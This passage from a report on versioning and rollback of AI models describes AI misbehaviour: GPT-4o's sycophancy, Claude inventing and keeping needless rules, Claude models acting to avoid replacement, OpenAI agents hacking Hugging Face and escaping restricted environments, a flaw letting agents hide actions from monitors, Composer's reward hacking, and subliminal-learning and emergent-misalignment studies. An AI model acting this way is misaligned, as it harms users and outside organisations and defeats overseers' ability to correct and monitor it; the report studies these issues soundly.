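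OpenAI had described the restored model as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. It went back to serving hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The reporters don't assign each case to a version, so the cases can't show how much harm GG did, but they show why being better than the withdrawn version is a weak standard for choosing a version to restore.

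Keeping GG didn't help anyone notice that HH was worse. OpenAI could have given both versions the same conversations and counted the flattering replies, but it had no test that did this. Users noticed the problem, perhaps only because the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, said people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it, and he expected later systems to be subtler. The difference between the two versions supports his view, since HH lasted less than a week, while GG, whose flattery was less conspicuous, remained in use after the scandal.

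OpenAI also had to decide whether to use a stored copy. It reverted to GG only after a public embarrassment, because doing so meant withdrawing a model that had won its A/B test. It declined to revert to a version older than GG, which would have removed abilities that customers valued and which it was under less public pressure to do.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

The post-mortem contains a list of changes to the release process. OpenAI said that it would:

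- treat problems of behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec;
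- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The best evidence of progress is in testing. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

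These are large improvements, but a grade used for both training and testing can overstate them, because the model may learn to avoid the habits the grader detects and keep subtler ones. The figures from real users are better evidence, though they also depend on how OpenAI measures sycophancy. Outside researchers provide some support. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

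In August, OpenAI was still developing its tests for emotional harm. On 3 October it updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so they are harder than ordinary use but more likely to show when a new version is worse.

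OpenAI has partly kept its promise about announcements. Its release notes now cover small changes, such as a March 2026 update that cut down on teasing phrases like "You'll never believe". Some entries list limitations, such as a voice upgrade that might lower audio quality, but many list none. In February 2026 the company disclosed that on 10 January it had accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers under the "Extended" setting, and had restored the setting 25 days later. The notes up to August 2026 do not mention an alpha phase, though OpenAI could have run one without announcing it there.

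The same notes also record that on 6 June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The update had only been meant to improve the length of replies. OpenAI didn't have to wait for users to complain, but its tools were already counting flags, and a model that merely flattered people might not have raised any.

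It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that users liked. When it presented the sycophancy scores, the company did not say what score would stop a launch. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI still had a commercial incentive to overrule its testers, but not that it did so again.

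### The three episodes side by side

The dates of the three episodes are less certain than they look in a table. For Bing, Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) reproduces a user's public complaint from 13 February, and Fortune (2023) quotes Microsoft as saying it had already updated the service several times in response to feedback, without details of those updates. For Grok, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) links the antisemitic posts to prompt changes over the 4 July weekend, while xAI dates the fault to a code change on 7 July.

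| | Bing chat, 2023 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of fault | 7 February, at launch; possibly November 2022 in an earlier test version | 24 April; milder form by March | 7 July, about 11 PM Pacific, according to xAI; possibly the weekend before |
| First public notice | By 13 February | By 26 April | By 6 July |
| First mitigation | Unspecified updates, date unknown; cap on conversation length on 17 February | New system prompt, late on 27 April | Bot disabled on 8 July, about 3:13 PM Pacific |
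| Full reversal | Unknown; Microsoft gradually relaxed the cap | About 29 April, to the late-March version | Instructions deleted within days, exact time unknown |
| Layer corrected | Conversation limits; any change to the weights unknown | System prompt, then weights | Surrounding code and system prompt |
| Who noticed | Users and journalists | Users; some staff had doubts before release | Users and journalists; xAI says it also saw the replies on the morning of 8 July |

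## Where rollback fails even when earlier versions are kept

OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update because it knew which release to suspect, the model's flattery was obvious enough for users to notice within days, and every copy of the faulty weights ran on servers it controlled. A developer that has kept all its old versions may still lack one of these advantages. The fault may come from something other than the weights, or build up over several releases. Customers may refuse to give up the faulty model. Other people may hold copies of it or have trained new models on its output, and its agents may already have taken actions that restoring an earlier version cannot undo.

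### Faults outside the weights

On 5 August 2025 a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Users complained early that month, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

On 25 August, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's chips began to make the system occasionally choose very unlikely tokens, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. On 26 August, a rewrite of the code that picks each token exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. Then on 29 August, a routine change to how the company spreads traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected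 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous one, so some people got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

The following spring, Anthropic published a similar account about its programming assistant, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). Again, three causes overlapped and the model's weights had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the problems users saw varied widely depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on.

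| Fault | Introduced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix began 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Unlikely tokens in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug exposed by new code | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Claude's earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
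| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

Reinstalling older weights would not have helped in any of these cases. Opus 3, which dates from early 2024, also seems to have given worse answers in the summer of 2025, because Anthropic was running it with newer code. Returning to older code had limits too. In December 2024 engineers had patched a related problem, and the patch also hid the compiler bug. They removed the patch in the August rewrite because they believed they had fixed the cause. Undoing the rewrite hid the bug again without fixing it, and Anthropic later switched to a slightly slower method that avoided it.

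Testing helped little. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults of 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In 2026 the line about reply length passed several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning got past human and automated code review, and engineers took over a week to find its cause because it appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour.

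Anthropic reversed four of the six faults by going back to an earlier state of some code or setting, which supports keeping versions. If a company recorded every change to every layer, it could in principle restore the whole system to a given date without finding the cause, but somebody would have to choose the date. Complaints spiked on 29 August 2025, so the natural choice would have been the day before, when all three faults were already present. Going back to 4 August would have removed them, but it would also have undone a month of other improvements and security fixes, and few managers would have accepted that because of complaints that looked like noise.

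Diagnosis may become easier. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code change from March, along with the surrounding code, and the model found the bug, which Opus 4.6 had missed. The company has also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system. Such tests could have caught the routing error, which would not show up in a test of the model alone because it came from how the company ran the model.

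### Small changes that add up

Developers usually compare a new version with the one it will replace. For example, a firm might measure how often its assistant agrees with a user's false statement and hold back a release if the rate has risen by more than two percentage points since the previous version.

| Version | Rate of agreement with false statements | Change from previous version | Change from version 1 |
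|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | | |
| 2 | 3.0% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 4.5% | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 6.3% | +1.8 | +4.3 |
| 5 | 8.2% | +1.9 | +6.2 |
| 6 | 10.1% | +1.9 | +8.1 |

The firm releases all six versions, and the assistant ends up agreeing with false statements five times as often as it did at the start. If the firm had applied the same two-point rule to the difference from version 1, it would have stopped version 3. Comparing each version with the one before it catches sudden jumps. If the rate had kept growing by half at every step, version 4 would have reached 6.75%, and the firm would have held it back for being 2.25 points above version 3. But a firm with monthly releases could add almost 24 points in a year without breaking the rule.

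A fixed baseline also makes it easier to distinguish real changes from chance. Suppose the firm tests each version on 1,000 conversations. The difference between 2% and 3% is then about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so a manager could reasonably dismiss it. The difference between 2% and 4.5% is more than three standard errors. A firm that looks only at single small steps can dismiss each one as chance.

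GPT-4o's flattery grew over at least two updates, and OpenAI went back only as far as the milder one. Comparing a model with the previous version can also fail to reveal a fault if both versions have it. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the same excess of caution in two of its models, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. During a long task, Claude may make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic denied some users' accusations that it had trained Claude to sabotage their machine-learning projects, but admitted that it had restricted research into language models without telling users. It withdrew those restrictions on 10 June 2026, two days after introducing them. They were easy to reverse, but for the over-caution Anthropic suggested that users ask Claude to review its rules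 and drop the unnecessary ones, and it promised a correction in future versions without giving a date.

The remedy for slow faults takes little effort as long as somebody keeps the old version in working order. The firm can put version 1 through any new test, as the coding firm did with its version 7. But version 1 may have faults of its own, so the firm still has to choose a good baseline. The comparison also becomes less informative as customers bring new kinds of work that version 1 never handled well. By version 6, going back to version 1 would mean losing five releases' worth of improvements, so the firm would probably try to train the fault away instead. A fixed ceiling, such as a rule that the rate must never exceed 4%, avoids some of these problems and needs no old version, but the firm has to decide in advance how much of a fault it will accept.

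### Models that users won't give up

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth or compared losing it to losing a friend. Within a day Sam Altman said that paying customers would get GPT-4o back, and within a week they had it. He conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

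OpenAI could run both versions, and its own tests had found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it reinstated GPT-4o because its customers wanted it. Their attachment may have come partly from the sycophancy, since people who enjoy agreement will miss a model that agreed with them. Other users had ordinary reasons, such as a writer whose prompts worked well with GPT-4o and might have taken weeks to adapt.

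On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the plan. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that meant several hundred thousand people. Programmers could still use GPT-4o in their own software for the time being.

The protests therefore delayed the retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. In that time, OpenAI adjusted the personality of its newer models, and most customers switched on their own. The notice also gave people time to adapt. But OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with something most users liked at least as well, and it could wait. Six months would be a long time to keep running a model with a dangerous fault.

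### What a promise to keep old weights secures

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. The company did so mainly for reasons other than rollback, citing users who value particular models, researchers who want to study old ones, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which Claude models had taken harmful steps to avoid replacement. It did not promise to keep retired models available to the public, because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. It has since made an exception for Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users.

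Anthropic's promise to keep its retired models lets it load one years from now, run a new test on it and find out whether a habit is old or recent. Outsiders generally can't do this, because the promise doesn't give them access. The promise also doesn't oblige the company to bring a model back, whatever the test shows, and it may not hold if the company goes bankrupt.

Restoring a model's weights may also not restore the behaviour people remember. The same weights can give worse answers when the code around them changes, as happened with Opus 3 in 2025. To restore a model as it was, a developer needs the old system prompt, filters and token-selection code, and chips that can still run all of this.

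Publishing a model's weights gives users a stronger guarantee that they can return to it. xAI did this for Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Once thousands of people hold copies, access no longer depends on the developer's goodwill or solvency, but the developer also loses the power to withdraw the model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2. They took the weights down almost immediately, explaining that they had forgotten to test the model for toxicity, which the company required before release. By then other people had downloaded the files, and some of them uploaded the model again elsewhere. Microsoft had acted quickly, but it had no way to reach those copies.

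Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model offline, train it further and share the result under a new name. A corrected version helps only those who install it. Many would, since people who build products usually want the better model. Websites that host the weights can also remove the official copy and warn its users, and outsiders can test and repair the model themselves. These measures work well for ordinary faults, which nobody wants to keep, but they fail when someone wants the fault, such as a willingness to help with fraud.

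### Traits that pass to later models

Developers often train a new model (the student) partly on text written by an older one (the teacher), a practice known as distillation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) observes that practitioners already train on the outputs of strong competing models, so a student and its teacher may belong to different companies.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a student model can pick up a trait that its training text never mentions. They instructed a teacher model, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. Asked in many different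 wordings for its favourite animal, it named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such rise.

The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in other ways too. They filtered its number lists, even removing numbers with unpleasant associations such as 666. Students trained on those lists still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher and 0% for the original model.

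Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original output by roughly JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, using squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which can never be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. The proof covers only a single small step, while real training takes many, so experiments are needed to show how strong the effect is in practice.

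Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a training method that uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate without this training was 8.9%.

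Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute part of this. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) differs between ranks, and when they tuned it for each one, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all been trained. But the effect also grew with the number of different examples, and with far more data it appeared even in students whose weights had all been trained. That weakens the objection, because commercial developers have a great deal of data.

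A model trained on another model's output picks up its preferences more readily when the two share an origin. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on small models whose starting weights and training data could be compared. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on the data in a different order, 19% of students passed that mark, with a median rise of 0.8 points. So a firm that builds version 9 from the same base as version 8, using text that version 8 wrote, has more reason to worry about inherited traits than a competitor that copies its answers.

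Checking the student for the teacher's exact fault may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits also pass on, so a teacher with one favourite colour can make its student favour similar ones. In experiments in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned behaviour passed on even when the student wrote the training text and the teacher only scored it.

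All these researchers planted the trait on purpose, and none of them traced a fault in a commercial product to this route. Withdrawing version 8 does not fix a version 9 that has already learned from it. A developer that keeps records of which model wrote which training data could return to a checkpoint from before the contamination and train again without the suspect text. But a company that collected version 8's answers from the web may lack those records and not know that its own model is affected.

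### What agents have already done

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The intrusion took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and published its first statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

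Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and gained access to credentials and some internal data. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

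A developer can stop such agents within minutes by shutting them down. The victim then has to replace its credentials, inspect its machines and restore what the agents changed, much of which it can do from backups. But if data has left its systems, the victim can't be sure that nobody kept a copy. Testing a model before public release, the usual argument for versioned releases, didn't prevent this damage because it happened during the testing.

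After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next flagship, Astra. In September it stopped training its most capable models, the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The headline links the decision to agents that had probed government websites, while OpenAI's account centres on a research model that had gained limited internet access. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

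The shelved release is a point in favour of versions. GPT-6.1 Astra had a name, test results and a planned date, so OpenAI could decide not to release it without taking away anything the public was already using. The pauses were harder to sustain. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it let teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and made repairs after some succeeded. OpenAI said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitoring.

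The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By late October the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each now has to search its own systems for anything the agents may have left behind or taken.

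## How systems that learn after release change, and how far they drift

The faults in Bing, Grok and GPT-4o arose in systems whose weights stayed fixed between releases. In late 2026 companies still run their large commercial language models this way, but many products now learn from use. Chat assistants store notes for later sessions, and Cursor retrains its models on users' reactions several times a day. Researchers have also built agents that learn from their own completed work. In most of their experiments, the agents became more likely to carry out harmful requests, even when all the earlier work had been harmless. How well these results apply to commercial products depends on how closely each experiment resembles ordinary use.

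### Where a system keeps what it has learned

The three levels of continual learning (CL) that Pacchiardi and colleagues count differ in what changes and in how long the change lasts.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1, in-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes earlier turns into account |
| CL2, storage-based | A store outside the model | Across sessions | Memory in ChatGPT; skill files that agents read |
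| CL3, parameter-based | The weights, or the agent's own architecture | Across sessions | Mostly research systems |

On each turn, a learning system uses an update rule U to compute its new internal state, z′ = U(z, x, y, r), from the old state z, the input x, the output y and feedback r from the environment. Two copies of the same release that serve different people receive different inputs, so their behaviour diverges. A system's answers also influence what its users ask next, so it partly produces the material it learns from.

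The definition excludes one-time fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) started by a user, and new versions from a developer, because neither adapts to experience continuously and by itself. Cursor's method is a borderline case because the company tests and releases every checkpoint, but trains each one on user activity from the previous few hours.

### Notes for one user and notes for many

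*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent learns from stored notes. After the agent finishes a task, the system condenses a record of what it did and feedback on how it went into a short note, which it adds to a memory M. When a new task x arrives, the system searches M for relevant notes, M(x), and puts them into the model's input next to the task. The model π, whose weights stay unchanged, then produces the answer y = π([x; M(x)]). A chat assistant does much the same with notes about a person, for example that she is vegetarian.

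Several running copies, or instances, of an agent can share one memory, so a note that one instance writes after serving a customer affects how all the others serve theirs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists three ways a model's goals could change after release: the developer may lose control over how the model generalises from new experience, an agent may reason about its objectives and revise them, and values may spread between instances through shared memory or shared training.

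Some firms sell this kind of learning separately from the model. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a start-up whose technology learns an organisation's procedures and its employees' unwritten knowledge, then uses them to refine each prompt before it reaches a large commercial model. The start-up argues that the models firms use do not learn continuously from such knowledge and, like new employees, need the same guidance repeatedly. The founders have an interest in that claim, but independent researchers describe the large models in the same way.

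### Cursor's live retraining

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company trains the model on whether users accept or ignore each suggestion. In the post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

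The training method, called a policy gradient, estimates how to raise the average reward. For each suggestion a that the model made in a situation s, it calculates the direction in weight space that would make that suggestion more probable and multiplies it by the reward:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

Averaged over many suggestions, this makes the kinds users accept more common and the kinds they reject rarer. In September 2025 Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures suggest that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed far fewer.

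The gains were smaller for Composer, the coding agent with a five-hour cycle. In A/B tests that Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. Cursor gave no margins of error, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

The same post describes two unwanted changes. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded training examples with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because it then received no penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of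 replies containing an edit would have fallen steeply.

These two cases are the best evidence here of drift under live training, because they involve a commercial product and real users. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They also show a limit, at least so far, on how such training can go wrong, since a programmer notices when an assistant stops editing code. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulated test. That is fair for coding tools, but it would not have helped with GPT-4o, whose users rewarded the flattery.

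### Recommender systems and Tay

Companies that recommend videos and advertisements updated model weights during use years before anyone did this with a chatbot. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that predicts how each user will react to each item. Engineers first train a model on historical data. After deployment, the system logs what users do, matches each action with data about what it had shown them, trains on the result immediately, and copies the new weights to the servers that answer requests.

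Most of the weights are in embedding tables, which hold a separate list of numbers for every user and every item. A whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes, so Monolith sends only the entries that have changed since the last copy. If 100,000 entries change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes. The layers that all users share change more slowly, and the system copies them once a day when traffic is low. The live model therefore combines weights of different ages and does not match any single tested version.

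ByteDance had good commercial reasons to keep updating its models after release. In a simulation with a week of public data on ad clicks, its engineers trained a model on the first five days and kept updating it through the last two. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above one that nobody clicked. The model scored about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every half hour. A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed a much larger gain, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. The engineers don't explain why the two results differ so much.

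Monolith also stores a complete copy of its training servers' weights every day, in case a machine fails. The engineers had expected to need more frequent copies, but daily ones worked almost as well. If each of 1,000 servers had a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one would fail about every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure would lose one day of learning about 15,000 of them. A continually updated system can therefore keep checkpoints, though ByteDance kept these to recover from hardware failures, not to undo bad behaviour.

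The paper uses the term "concept drift" for changes in what users want, which are a reason to keep updating the system. It did not measure whether the updates made the recommendations worse for users in other ways. A recommender also produces only a ranking, so it has fewer ways to go wrong than a system that can write code or send messages.

Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, promising that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. It is unclear how much Tay learned from its users, although people often attribute the posts to such learning. Some of the worst posts were sentences that users had asked Tay to repeat. Others came without such a request and may have reflected stored phrases, changes to the model, or text it had processed before launch.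 Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not publish enough about Tay's design to establish where these other posts came from.

### Changing a language model's weights during use

Language models have lagged behind recommenders in learning after release, largely because of catastrophic forgetting. Goemans and colleagues wrote in June that progress on continual learning could let a safe model drift, either because malicious users feed it bad data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. According to the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, researchers often name continual learning as a major missing part of modern AI, but many techniques for testing and aligning models assume a single model that stays the same.

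According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google Research has published one of the more developed proposals, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni described on 27 October. Their model alternates between a wake phase and a sleep phase. While awake, it takes input and stores new information in fast, short-term components. During sleep it takes no input. It first activates small dormant modules and trains them to reproduce what the short-term components contain, so that new facts get fresh weights instead of overwriting old ones. It then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them, and trains on those that remain.

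In the reported tests, the model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss on the earlier ones, whereas standard fine-tuning caused it to forget them. The method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people define. Search Engine Journal discusses its use in Google's products only as a possibility. If Google did adopt it, each sleep phase would be a natural time to save and test a checkpoint, so the model could be easier to correct than one that changes with every message.

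Models that edit their own weights directly are less advanced. In the Illinois preprint, three of the eight reported sessions under the main procedure ended in a submitted edit and five in withdrawal, and smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, according to The Rio Times. The preprint calls for a person to approve every model made this way. The newspaper also reports a blog post from MIT researchers in which GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable system, changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Large gains from tiny edits are encouraging for anyone who wants models to learn efficiently, but they also mean that a tiny edit could do a lot of damage.

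### Harmless training that weakens safety

Developers now usually train a model's skills first and its refusals of dangerous requests near the end. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety training, which a system loses if it keeps learning after release. Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning support the worry that later learning could weaken those refusals.

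In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on standard instructions, with no harmful examples, made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that later studies found the same in several families of open-weight models, including when they were fine-tuned with LoRA. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews results in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo refused far fewer dangerous prompts after fewer than 100 training steps on standard data, with most of the drop in the first five steps. In some cases, 100 harmless examples were enough to reduce refusals.

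One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the model. *SafeTune* describes safety as concentrated in a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move, and training on almost any broad task shifts the weights along some of those few. This would explain why training on new tasks that differ from the safety data often harms safety. That evidence contradicts a simpler theory tested in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, which predicts little harm from such tasks because it assumes that training moves the weights in random directions.

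Some training examples damage a model's safety training more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of subjects and sorted the examples by the size of their gradients, roughly how far each one pushes the weights. Examples with large gradients caused most of the damage and drove the models back towards their behaviour before safety training. Examples with moderate gradients taught the new task with little damage. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage should compound as a model learns one subject after another, which matters for any system that keeps learning.

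These experiments only partly resemble learning from real use. Instruction datasets consist almost entirely of requests that the assistant fulfils, so a model trained on them may learn to fulfil every request. Real users also reject answers, and a company such as Cursor tests every checkpoint before release. But users mostly reward an assistant for doing what they ask, so live training could have a similar effect, and it has no fixed end. The amount of damage also varies. *SafeTune* cites an audit of publicly released models in which different versions from the same family scored very differently on safety benchmarks.

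### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can have wider effects. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions answers saying that AI should enslave humanity. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a class, the wider effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned what the examples implied about the assistant's character, not just the code.

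Later work found the effect outside programming. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. It also used a set of risky financial advice and a set of prudent financial advice to check whether the results carried over. Harmful advice clearly shifted the models towards self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests, far more than correct advice did.

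The study is mainly about telling real drift from chance. In its example, a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. That more than doubles the rate, but with 1,000 answers from each version, it means four bad answers against nine, which could easily be chance. A tester would need roughly 2,000 answers from each to reach the usual threshold for significance. Many small drifts in the literature may therefore be noise, and many real ones may have gone unnoticed.

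Emergent misalignment experiments are quite artificial as examples of learning from use, because customers don't supply thousands of examples of the same concealed fault. The mixed medical data are closer to real use. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a milder case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" conversational personality also made it mention goblins more often. The training included nothing harmful, but it changed a habit that seemed unrelated to the one it rewarded. Rewards based on users' reactions could easily have similar side effects.

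### Agents that learn from their own work

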